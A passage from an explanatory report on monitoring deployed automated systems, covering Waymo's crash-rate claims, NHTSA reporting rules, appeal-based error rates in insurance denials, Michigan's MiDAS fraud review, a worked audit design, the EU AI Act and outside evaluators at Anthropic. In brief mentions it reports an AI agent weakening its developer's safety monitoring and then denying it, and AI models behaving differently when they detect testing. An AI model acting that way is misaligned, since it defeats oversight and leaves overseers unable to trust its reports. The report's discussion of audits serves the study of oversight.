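3. It divides by 0.68, the share of injury crashes that police hear about, which gives 3.77.

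Without the third step, which corrects for unreported crashes, the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. The correction accounts for about 327 of the 841 injury crashes that Waymo calculates its cars avoided. It is a national estimate, and reporting may differ between cities. If police in Waymo's cities missed half of all injury crashes, the reduction would be 87%. Waymo's confidence intervals don't include this uncertainty.

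For minor crashes the correction is much larger. If police miss 60% of them, the true human rate is 2.5 times the recorded one. Another passage on Waymo's site gives the share as 69.7%, which would make the true rate 3.3 times the recorded one. This is a good reason to concentrate on serious crashes, as Waymo does. Its cars were in 82% fewer crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed, a figure that involves no correction for unreported crashes.

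The first step counts vehicles because counting crashes would be unfair to Waymo. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A driverless car that hits somebody else's car after 100 miles has crashed at the same rate as each of those drivers, but it would look twice as dangerous if its rate were compared with the number of human crashes per mile.

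### Checking Waymo's figure from outside

In *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) instead left the human crash rate unchanged and removed the driverless crashes that an ordinary person would not have reported to police. To do this, they read the companies' written accounts of 736 crashes between 2021 and 2024 and judged each one.

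Researchers judged that 64 of 372 crashes involving Waymo cars with no driver were, or might have been, serious enough to report. The result depends on which crashes are counted. Counting all 372 would give Waymo 7.4 crashes per million miles, 83% more than the human rate of 4.06. Counting only the 64 gives 1.28, which is 68% below the human rate, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. Waymo's advantage would disappear if the researchers had wrongly excluded about 139 of the other 308 crashes.

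That much error seems unlikely. The companies' reports mention police involvement in 68% of the crashes that the researchers classed as reportable, 42% of the doubtful ones and 16% of the rest. Teoh and colleagues suggest that their count may, if anything, be too high, but it could equally be slightly too low. The percentages imply that police were involved in about 180 crashes across all companies, slightly more than the 159 that the study counted.

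The study also found 81% fewer injury crashes, which is very close to Waymo's own figure. The agreement is partly a coincidence, because the two benchmarks differ a great deal in San Francisco. The table gives human injury crashes per million miles:

| City | Waymo's benchmark | The same, without the correction for unreported crashes | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
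| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.69 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 2.21 | 1.42 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 4.56 | 1.27 |

The likely reason is Waymo's weighting by location, which it introduced in late 2024 according to its release notes (Waymo, 2025). Teoh and colleagues used the average for the whole urban area around San Francisco, including suburbs, while Waymo's benchmark gives more weight to the streets its cars use. San Francisco supplies more than half of the human crashes in Waymo's comparison, so the choice of rate there affects the overall result considerably. With Teoh and colleagues' rate for that city, corrected for unreported crashes, Waymo's overall reduction would be 71%. Also dropping the correction everywhere would lower it to 57%. Both changes probably understate Waymo's reduction, since dense streets are more dangerous and people do fail to report crashes. Waymo publishes its mileage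 by small area, so anyone who doubts the weighting can redo it.

Outsiders can't check everything in the two studies, because both depend on crash reports that Waymo wrote and mileage that Waymo measured. Nearly all the written accounts that Teoh and colleagues read had some text redacted, and a few were redacted entirely. Some AI developers now let assessors work inside their companies. An assessor inside Waymo could compare the reports with the cars' recordings.

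In October 2023 a driverless car run by Cruise, then owned by General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had thrown into its path, and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first report to NHTSA left out the dragging. The company later admitted to filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. The omission was hard to sustain because the victim was badly injured and there was video of the crash. A company could more easily leave out a minor injury, such as a sore neck, without being caught. AI agents can also give false accounts of their own actions. According to ABC News, OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that an agent had weakened the company's safety monitoring and then denied it.

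Insurance claims are a better check on the number of crashes because they come from people who want to be paid. Waymo cites a study that the reinsurer Swiss Re carried out with the company. It covered 25 million miles and found 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. Waymo could not easily hide those claims, but it did supply the mileage.

### What the 82% leaves out

Waymo's figure covers only surface streets. On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Sataua reports that three cars had driven into an active construction closure on Route 101 and that another had tried to get around Highway Patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt and there were no collisions, so the events would not have counted as crashes even if the comparison had included freeways.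 Waymo's crash figure and the regulator's hazard finding can both be right because they measure different things.

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Fortune that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so today's technology may differ from what drove many of those miles. Waymo answers this kind of objection by saying that most of the miles are recent, which is true, since its cars had driven only about 50 million driverless miles by the end of 2024. But a fault introduced by last month's update would barely change an average over 271 million miles.

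Some of the reduction in injuries comes from empty cars. Of the 64 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, 31 involved a car with nobody in it, whereas a human-driven car always has a driver who could be hurt. Only 6 of those 31 crashes caused an injury or possible injury, compared with 15 of the 33 involving occupied cars. If the rate had been the same for empty cars, there would have been about 29 such crashes instead of 21, and the reduction would be 66% instead of 75%, counting possible injuries for human drivers too. Waymo points out that its airbags fire even in empty cars, and the airbag figures show a similar reduction. Having fewer people in cars is also a real benefit, as long as the empty cars don't add much traffic.

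Deaths are still too rare to compare precisely. At the human rate in Teoh and colleagues' data, cars driving 271 million miles would be involved in about six fatal crashes, so a moderate difference in either direction could easily be due to chance.

None of these results apply to driverless cars in general, because Waymo is the only operator that publishes enough mileage to calculate a crash rate. Companies with high crash rates have a strong incentive not to publish their mileage voluntarily. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used mileage that companies had given a Californian regulator. It found that Waymo had a lower crash rate than human Uber drivers in San Francisco, but Cruise had a significantly higher one.

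Researchers can compare the mix of crash types without mileage data, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does for every company that reports to NHTSA. This can show where a system is relatively weak, but not whether it is safe. In Waymo's figures, for example, rear-end crashes make up about 17% of the human benchmark and 48% of Waymo's own injury crashes. Yet Waymo's rate of rear-end crashes is 48% lower than the human rate. They make up a larger share because its rate for other crashes is even further below the human one.

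### What American companies have to report

NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* sets out the current rules for driverless cars, which took effect in June 2025:

- A company must report a crash if its software was driving within the previous 30 seconds and the crash caused a death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, a tow, or property damage above a threshold. It must also report any crash in which a car struck a pedestrian or another vulnerable road user.
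- The most severe crashes are due within five days and the others monthly.
- A company that receives new information must update its report, but it has no duty to go looking for any.
- It does not have to say how many vehicles it runs or how far they drive.
- It can ask NHTSA to keep three things confidential: the software version, whether the car was in conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash.

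The new damage threshold brings the reports closer to what police record about human drivers. It also means that crash counts from before and after June 2025 aren't directly comparable, because a company's reported crashes could fall after that date without any change in how its cars drive.

The missing mileage is the larger gap, because a company with 50 crashes may be very safe or very dangerous, depending on whether its cars drove 50 million miles or one million. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS president David Harkey welcomed Waymo's results but said the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring" of a large expansion. Reading every account by hand, as Teoh and colleagues did, will soon take too long.

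The rules are looser for driver-assistance systems, which steer and brake but need an attentive human. Manufacturers no longer have to report a crash merely because the car needed towing. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticized this change. Many of these manufacturers learn of a crash only if the owner tells them. NHTSA warns that a company with good data links to its cars may report more crashes than one without them because it finds out about more. Ranking manufacturers by reported crashes would therefore penalize the ones that keep better records.

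In 2026 NHTSA asked for approval to keep collecting the reports for another three years. It is also planning a rule on how to assess automated driving, which would identify measures for tracking safety outcomes, according to the Office of Management and Budget's regulatory agenda.

### Why appeals are a poor measure of wrong denials

An insurer's record of its mistakes is far less complete than Waymo's. If an insurer's software denies 20,000 requests for care, patients appeal 200 of the denials, and reviewers reverse 180, the reversal rate on appeal is 90%. But nobody has reviewed the other 19,800 denials, so the share of all 20,000 that were wrong could be anywhere from 0.9%, if all the unreviewed denials were correct, to 99.9%, if none were.

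Where the truth lies between these limits depends on who appeals:

| How likely wrongly denied patients are to appeal, compared with others | Wrong denials | Share of all denials |
|---|---|---|
| Half as likely | 18,947 | 95% |
| Equally likely | 18,000 | 90% |
| 9 times as likely | 10,000 | 50% |
| 50 times as likely | 3,051 | 15% |
| 100 times as likely | 1,651 | 8% |

Patients with a strong case have more reason to appeal, and their doctors are more likely to encourage them. But the patients whom a wrong denial hurts most may be too ill to appeal. The appeals record cannot show which effect is stronger.

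Even the lower limit assumes that every reversal corrects a mistake. Some appeals succeed because a doctor sends in a missing test result, so the denial may have been reasonable given the information available. The insurer can also change the figures without changing which claims it denies. It can raise its reversal rate by giving in quickly to avoid hearings, or reduce the number of reversals by making it more tedious to appeal.

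American data suggest how large the gap can be. KFF, a health-policy research organisation, found that in 2023 patients in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the public insurance for older Americans, appealed 11.7% of denied requests for advance approval. Insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of the appealed denials. Reviewers for the federal health department's inspector general had earlier examined a random sample of 250 denials of advance approval from one week in 2019, and found that 13% of the requests, give or take about four points, met Medicare's coverage rules. The years and insurers differ, and the sample did not single out decisions that involved AI. Still, the random sample puts the share of wrong denials much closer to the lowest figure the appeals data allow (just under 10%) than to the reversal rate.

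### The lawsuit over nH Predict

UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, faces a lawsuit over an algorithm called nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient leaving hospital will need care in a nursing home or similar facility. The families of two deceased patients sued in November 2023, alleging that the company used the estimates to override doctors and cut off care. They put the tool's error rate at 90% because more than 90% of the denials that patients appealed were reversed, and they say that only about 0.2% of patients appeal.

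Together, the plaintiffs' two figures are consistent with anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98% of denials being wrong. The 0.2% appeal rate also resembles KFF's estimate for a different market, the plans people buy for themselves under the Affordable Care Act. Medicare Advantage patients seem to appeal far more often, at least when an insurer refuses advance approval. The plaintiffs' headline number therefore can't establish how often the tool is wrong, though none of this shows that the tool is accurate.

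UnitedHealth says it does not use nH Predict to make coverage decisions. It describes the tool as a guide that helps inform families and care providers about what a patient may need, and says its decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. If so, a mistaken denial might not be the algorithm's error. But the news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the length the algorithm predicted. Under such a target, the predictions would look very accurate when compared with actual stays, because staff would be making the stays match them.

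In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed five of the seven claims, leaving those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. The case then moved towards discovery, in which each side can demand the other's documents. The surviving claims rest on plan documents stating that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The plaintiffs could therefore win without proving an error rate, and the court may never determine one. The public would learn more about the error rate from an independent review of a few hundred randomly chosen denials than from the appeals figures.

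### Michigan's review of its own fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency did eventually review its old decisions. In October 2013 it had begun using a system called MiDAS to detect fraud. The system compared claimants' details with employers' records and could treat a mismatch as fraud without anyone reviewing the case. The agency demanded repayment with penalties of up to four times the amount, and took money from wages and tax refunds. Many people never saw the notices, some of which went to online accounts they no longer used, and so missed the deadline to appeal.

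After lawsuits and federal pressure, the state reviewed its fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015:

| How the agency reached the finding | Findings | Share that the review found wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MiDAS alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| MiDAS with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

In all, about 70% of the findings were wrong. This is much stronger evidence than a 70% reversal rate on appeal would be, because the claimants did not choose which cases were reviewed. The agency also had a strong incentive to defend its earlier work, so it probably did not exaggerate the number of mistakes. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action by people it had wrongly accused.

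The review shows how misleading the original record was. Until the state reopened the cases, a fraud finding that nobody had appealed looked the same in its files as a proven fraud. The table doesn't show that human involvement halved the error rate, because staff may have handled different kinds of cases from the ones MiDAS decided alone, and a 44% error rate is still terrible. A wrong finding of fraud also doesn't always mean that the claimant was owed the money, since people can be overpaid through an honest mistake.

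## What should monitoring after deployment require?

Michigan's review came only after tens of thousands of wrong fraud findings. Post-deployment monitoring, the continuing measurement of a deployed system's performance and harms, should produce that kind of evidence within months. This depends more on who keeps the records and how an auditor chooses cases to check than on collecting more data.

### What to set up, and which failures it prevents

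The operator should log every decision the system was involved in. Each entry should show the software version, the system's output, whether anyone saw that output before deciding, and the final decision. Outsiders can't tell which American strikes in Somalia used Maven, and UnitedHealth and the families suing it disagree about what part nH Predict plays in denials. A log would make both questions easier to answer. Recording the version lets an evaluator score each update separately.

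Before launch, the operator should write down what counts as an error and what error rate would end the system's use. Otherwise the operator can pick a definition after seeing the results. In the ShotSpotter example, changing only how unresolved alerts were counted moved the figure from 13% to 97%.

The threshold also needs a rule for inconclusive audits. If the system stops only when an audit proves that errors are too common, the operator benefits from a small audit, because a small sample proves very little. The operator has a reason to pay for a larger sample if the system may continue only when an audit shows that errors are below the limit, since a small sample may not be enough to show this.

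Someone whose interests differ from the operator's should keep a second record of outcomes. Hospitals, for example, count gunshot wounds that police might prefer to record as less serious. The second record has to rest on separate evidence, because it will repeat the same mistakes if it copies the operator's files or if the software uses it as an input.

An auditor should then check cases at random, including ones the system did not flag. An agency that reviews only flagged cases will never find the ones the system missed, and waiting for appeals will show it only the cases of people who complain.

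Audits show how often a system is wrong, but not what would have happened without it. To find that out, the operator has to choose at random which cases or offices use the system. If it can't install the software everywhere at once, it can randomize the order in which offices get it.

Evaluators should report results as ranges and state how much of the record they assume may be wrong, because a single precise figure can hide that assumption.

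The operator also shouldn't have sole control of the data, since it could scrap the database, as the Pentagon did. An outside body can copy the data every night. If the data are too sensitive to copy, the outside body can instead hold a cryptographic fingerprint of each file, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the file. However, a matching fingerprint doesn't show that an entry was true when it was written.

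### A benefit-fraud screen from launch to verdict

Suppose an invented agency receives 100,000 benefit claims a year and wants software to choose which ones to investigate. Until now, caseworkers have referred claims that looked suspicious to them. A state auditor, who answers to the legislature and not to the agency, oversees a one-year trial. They agree on four rules before it starts:

- Fraud means knowingly giving false information to get more money. An honest mistake is not fraud.
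- Chance decides whether the software or a caseworker screens each claim. Each method can refer 2,000 claims to investigators.
- The software passes only if the audit puts the share of its fraud findings that are wrong below 10%, including the top of the 95% interval. A file that the agency can't produce counts as wrong.
- Permission to use the software lapses after the year unless the auditor confirms that it passed.

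| Record | Who keeps it |
|---|---|
| Which method screens each claim | The auditor, who draws the lots |
| Scores, referrals and fraud findings | The agency, with a copy to the auditor every night |
| Complaints from claimants | An independent ombudsman |
| True outcomes of sampled claims | The auditor, from interviews and bank statements |

The auditor doesn't rely on employers' payroll reports because the software already uses them, so an error in the reports could make both the software and the audit wrong.

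At the end of the year, the auditor checks 300 fraud findings from each method, chosen at random, and 1,000 of the claims in each group that ended without a fraud finding:

| | Software | Caseworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Claims screened | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Fraud findings | 900 | 600 |
| Wrong findings in the sample of 300 | 45 (15%) | 18 (6%) |
| Estimated correct findings | 765 | 564 |
| Estimated wrong findings | 135 | 36 |
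| Frauds in the sample of 1,000 other claims | 10 | 14 |
| Estimated recall | 61% | 45% |

According to the agency's records, the software found 50% more fraud than the caseworkers, and neither method missed any. The audit shows a 36% gain and almost four times as many wrong findings. The recall estimates are rough because they depend on the 10 and 14 frauds in the last samples. The software's recall could be anywhere from about 46% to 75%. The number of correct findings is a better comparison because random assignment should give both groups about the same amount of fraud.

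The interval for the software's share of wrong findings runs from 11% to 19%, so the software fails and the agency goes back to caseworkers. This result doesn't depend much on the auditor being right, because more than half of the 45 judgements against the software would have to be mistaken for it to pass.

The result depends on the definition of fraud. Of the 45 findings counted as wrong, five had missing files and 28 involved people who had made honest mistakes. If the agency had been allowed to count any inaccuracy as fraud, as the UK's Department for Work and Pensions did, only 17 findings would have been wrong. That is about 6%, with an interval entirely below 10%, so the software would have passed.

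The ombudsman's record can give an earlier warning. Suppose that after three months it contains 31 complaints about findings that began with the software and 9 about findings that began with caseworkers. Complaints can't establish an error rate, but random assignment makes claimants in the two groups about equally ready to complain. The difference is therefore a good reason for the auditor to draw the samples early.

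The agency may still want to catch the 200 or so extra frauds that the software found. Investigators may have trusted its scores too much, so the agency could rerun the trial with the scores hidden from them.

### Comparing a new system with the old process when there is no ground truth

The auditor in this example could establish the truth about 2,600 claims. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, describes four situations where evaluators can't do that. The truth may be unknowable, like what a jailed defendant would have done if released. It may be delayed, as when a supplier's fraud comes to light years after its approval. It may cost too much to establish, or an organisation may withhold it by choosing not to collect or disclose it.

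Their proposal is to estimate the marginal risk of a new system, meaning its risk minus the risk of the process it would replace, without measuring either one against the truth. Evaluators can compare the two in three ways:

- Predictability: does the system give the same answer when it sees the same case again, or the same case in different words?
- Capability: how well does it do on standard tests, how often does it agree with human reviewers, and how fast does it work?
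- Interaction dominance: which system wins in structured games, such as trying to change the other's mind?

Chen and colleagues tried the first two on an organisation that scores written applications. Two people score each application from 1 to 5 on several criteria, and a third steps in if their weighted totals differ by more than a set amount, such as one point. The researchers considered replacing one of the two scorers with a language model. They had it score each application ten times, and also gave it reworded and reordered versions.

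The model's scores were stable, but they differed systematically from people's. The model agreed with human reviewers less than they generally agreed with each other, and using it changed how often the third reviewer had to step in. There were also signs that it might favour large vendors. The study gives no figures for these results. It covers only the first two of the method's four phases, omitting those that calibrate the measures and combine them into an overall comparison.

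These comparisons can reveal some errors. If software gives opposite yes-or-no answers to the same claim on two runs, one answer must be wrong. So if 10% of its answers flip between runs, its average error rate across the two runs is at least 5%. If the software and a caseworker disagree on 12% of claims, their error rates must add up to at least 12%. But consistency puts no upper limit on errors, because software that wrongly accuses the same people every time is perfectly consistent.

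MARIA also assumes that the old process was tolerably safe. In Michigan, software could have matched the findings that staff helped make and still been wrong almost half the time. It would be a mistake to use the method when an organisation is withholding the truth, because the organisation could then get an easier test by refusing to collect outcomes. MARIA is most useful before launch, as a low-effort way to reject unstable systems and find disagreements that an auditor should examine.

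### What the law requires

The European Union has the most detailed rules. Its AI Act classes some uses as high-risk, including many in hiring, policing and access to essential services. Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it, to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current text, including the amendments EU lawmakers made in July 2026.

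The amendments postponed most of the high-risk rules. They also dropped a binding template for monitoring plans. The European Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, according to the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. The main dates are now:

| High-risk system | When the requirements apply |
|---|---|
| New, in a listed use such as policing or essential services | 2 December 2027 |
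| New, in a regulated product such as a medical device | 2 August 2028 |
| Already in use by a public authority | 2 August 2030, or earlier if its design changes significantly |
| Already in use by a private company | Only if its design changes significantly |

If the invented benefits agency were in the EU and launched its software today, it could probably run the same design until August 2030 without having to follow these rules.

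The monitoring duty may already formally apply to some systems. *Article 113* of the Act delays only three sections of Chapter III, and the duty is in Article 72, which belongs to a different chapter. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* therefore lists it as in force since 2 August 2026 for AI in certain regulated products. But the duty is to check that a system still meets the Chapter III requirements, and because those don't apply yet, it can require little for now.

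Even when fully applied, Article 72 leaves the monitoring to the provider, which has a lot to lose from bad results. It has no provision for random audits, a second record or an error rate that would stop the system. Article 73 adds a duty to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days, or 10 if somebody dies. The deadline is counted from when the provider or the organisation using the system becomes aware of the incident, so a wrong decision that nobody contests may never lead to a report.

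The Act does better on preserving evidence and giving regulators access to it. After a serious incident, a provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that might affect a later inquiry into the causes. Regulators can inspect a system's training and test data, and its source code if other checks aren't enough, but they need staff to do this. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that only a handful of member states had given notice of their official contact points by the summer of 2026, and that the guidance on incident reports was still unfinished.

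The Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military or national-security purposes. It does apply to police systems, but the monitoring duty in Article 72 doesn't cover "sensitive operational data" held by police, meaning data whose disclosure could jeopardize criminal proceedings. It should still be possible to monitor arrest totals or the locations of predicted hotspots, though a police force could try to interpret the exception too broadly. Purves and Jenkins (2023), in *A Machine Learning Evaluation Framework for Place-based Algorithmic Patrol Management*, noted that the US had no regulation aimed at police use of AI, which left oversight to developers, police departments and community representatives.

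American rules for medical devices are older and rely heavily on incident reports. A manufacturer must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, normally within 30 days. But if software misses a tumour on a scan, nobody can report the error until someone connects the later diagnosis with the scan. Makers of AI devices can also agree with the FDA in advance on which updates they will make and how they will test them. In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in everyday use, so it had evidently not yet settled on a method.

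The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has described the problems of monitoring but has not imposed any duties. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, drew on 87 papers and three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. They found no trusted standards for monitoring methods, and practitioners lacked reliable outcome data and agreed thresholds for action. One participant asked how anyone could trust companies' internal compliance checks "when there are many compliance failures".

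### Outside assessors at AI companies

In late 2026, the AI developer Anthropic began letting outside assessors work inside the company. They mostly study what AI models can do and how developers manage the risks, not whether a benefit claim was fraudulent. But they face a similar problem, because the company they assess holds the evidence.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, would get access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff moved into the company. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, but it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

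METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

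A UK House of Commons committee asked Anthropic about the redactions. Pip White (2026), who heads the company's UK and Ireland business, replied on 4 December that it could not share the omitted material even with the committee. White acknowledged that this made METR's work hard for others to verify.

Even so, the access gave the public information it would not otherwise have had. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) recounts that Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version of the same report, the company gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement was consistent with the company's estimate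 but left out how close that estimate was to two.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that the company could revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The October terms came a month after the essay, and their lack of a veto addresses part of its criticism. But a company that can withdraw access still has power over its assessor, even if it never withdraws it.

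Funding creates a similar problem. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that a second team of evaluators would come from Accenture, a consulting firm, and that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture and has acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better. No standards exist yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

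Anthropic also lists SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, as an evaluator, and reports early discussions with several others, including Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. Having several assessors could make up for some redactions, but only if Anthropic gives two teams access to the same redacted evidence so they can say whether they agree.

Anthropic describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence as a pledge by companies to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, so the number of auditors will probably grow. But without standards for access and reporting, a company could keep that pledge by hiring an auditor who sees or publishes very little.

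For systems that make decisions about people, a contract can avoid much of the secrecy problem by listing figures that the operator may never redact, such as how many cases the auditor sampled, how many were wrong and how many files were missing. The number of false fraud findings would not help a competitor build better software. This would have helped less at Anthropic, where the speed of research is itself commercially sensitive.

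### Objections to monitoring

Participants in workshops described by Rao and colleagues said that some organisations may avoid monitoring because it is expensive. If each check costs $200, the 2,600 checks in the benefits trial would cost $520,000. That is modest for a large agency, and far less than Michigan's settlement with the people it had wrongly accused. But a town with 5,000 claims a year would need almost as many checks as a large agency to get equally precise results. Small agencies that use the same software could pool their audits, but they would then learn only how it performs on average, not in each town.

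Audits also intrude on privacy. In the benefits trial, the auditor reads the bank statements of 2,000 people against whom the agency found nothing. Rao and colleagues report similar worries about activity logs, which may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent. Requiring the auditor to keep records confidential and publish only totals would help. The auditor should also leave payments running during a check, so that nobody loses income because they were picked at random. The audit would still intrude on some claimants, but fewer than 3%, and the agency can't find out whom its software wrongly clears without it.

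An army has better reasons for secrecy, since an enemy could learn from a list of targets how the army finds them. But it can keep a complete log without publishing it. During the war, it could give fingerprints of the log to a parliamentary committee or a court, then later show the files to inspectors with security clearance or release them after some years. The fingerprints would let inspectors check that nobody had rewritten the entries since, though they would still have trouble establishing who had died. Outsiders cannot force a government to accept any of this while the law exempts military systems.

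Operators may also game the audit. The benefits agency could relabel its "fraud" findings as "overpayments" and charge the same penalties, leaving very few fraud findings to audit. Defining the outcome by what happens to the claimant would be safer, for example as any decision that takes away money and adds a penalty. Rao and colleagues point to a newer form of gaming, in which AI models detect that they are being tested and may behave differently. Auditors can deal with this by sampling real decisions after the system has made them, so that neither the software nor the staff can identify the audited cases in advance. An operator could still improve its behaviour in every case because any of them might be audited, but the audit is meant to have that effect.

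Finally, an agency can defend letting chance decide which claimants face software that might falsely accuse them, as long as it doesn't know that the software is worse than caseworkers. The usual alternative is to use the software on everyone, which exposes twice as many people to the same risk and makes it much harder to learn whether caseworkers would have done better. Randomizing is harder to defend when a mistake can't be undone. A benefits agency can repay a claimant with interest, but an army can't reverse a strike, so it should compare targeting methods on old files before it uses a new one in combat.
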